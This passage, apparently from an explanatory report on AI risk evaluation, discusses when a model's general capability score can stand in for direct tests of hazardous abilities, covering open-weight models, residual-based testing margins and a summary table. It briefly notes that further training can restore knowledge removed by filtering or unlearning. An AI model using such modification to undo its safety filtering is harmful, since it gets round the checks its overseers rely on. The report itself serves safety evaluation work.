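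By this estimate, if only the leaders omit an ability, it might appear five to nine months later than it otherwise would. That delay could still be very useful, because defenders would have more time to fix software or prepare for an outbreak, and fewer people would have access to the ability in the meantime.

For an open-weight model, a forecaster should estimate the best score that a capable group could get by modifying it, because the score at release may not be the highest the model will reach. People can train it further, give it better tools or find better prompts, and the developer can't recall downloaded copies. Restoring filtered knowledge has taken few resources in published experiments. Adding a new skill can be harder, as OpenAI found when cyber training barely improved gpt-oss.

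A forecast of worldwide risk based only on general capability could also miss the first system with a dangerous design skill, because narrow models, such as protein models, have low general capability scores or none.

### When a general score is enough

A general score can justify skipping expensive tests if the model is far below the level at which the hazardous ability has appeared in other models. The size of the gap needed depends on the residuals, the differences between models' actual scores in the hazardous domain and the scores predicted from their general capability. If the residuals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, about 1 model in 100 will score at least 12 points higher in the hazardous domain than predicted. A regulator who wanted to miss no more than 1 in 100 would need to test every model within 12 points of the danger level, a gap equal to about ten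 months of progress.

If the danger level were Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5, a 12-point margin would include all three models in the table above, but not gpt-oss-120b, which scored 140.7. Opus 5 scored 161.6 on the same scale, so it would still have needed further testing under this rule.

The rule assumes that the danger level is known. If no model has yet shown an ability, as with Anthropic's threshold for new weapons, a general score can't show that a model near the frontier lacks it. The rule also assumes that the model's training was fairly ordinary. A model with extra training in a hazardous domain needs direct tests even if its general score is low.

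| Question | Is a general score enough? |
|---|---|
| Does an ordinary model far behind the frontier need trials with experts? | Usually |
| Roughly when will leading models reach a known level of hazardous knowledge? | Yes, to within several months if growth continues |
| Which of this year's leading models is best at exploiting software? | No |
| Did filtering or unlearning remove the knowledge? | No |
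| Is a model safe to release with open weights? | No, and the tests should include further training |
| Can a specialized biology model produce dangerous designs? | No |

Automated hazard tests cost far less than trials with people, so there is little reason to skip them even when a model's general score suggests low risk. They would catch some models that are much more dangerous than their general scores predict. Evaluators could then use the general score to help decide where biologists and security experts should spend their limited time.
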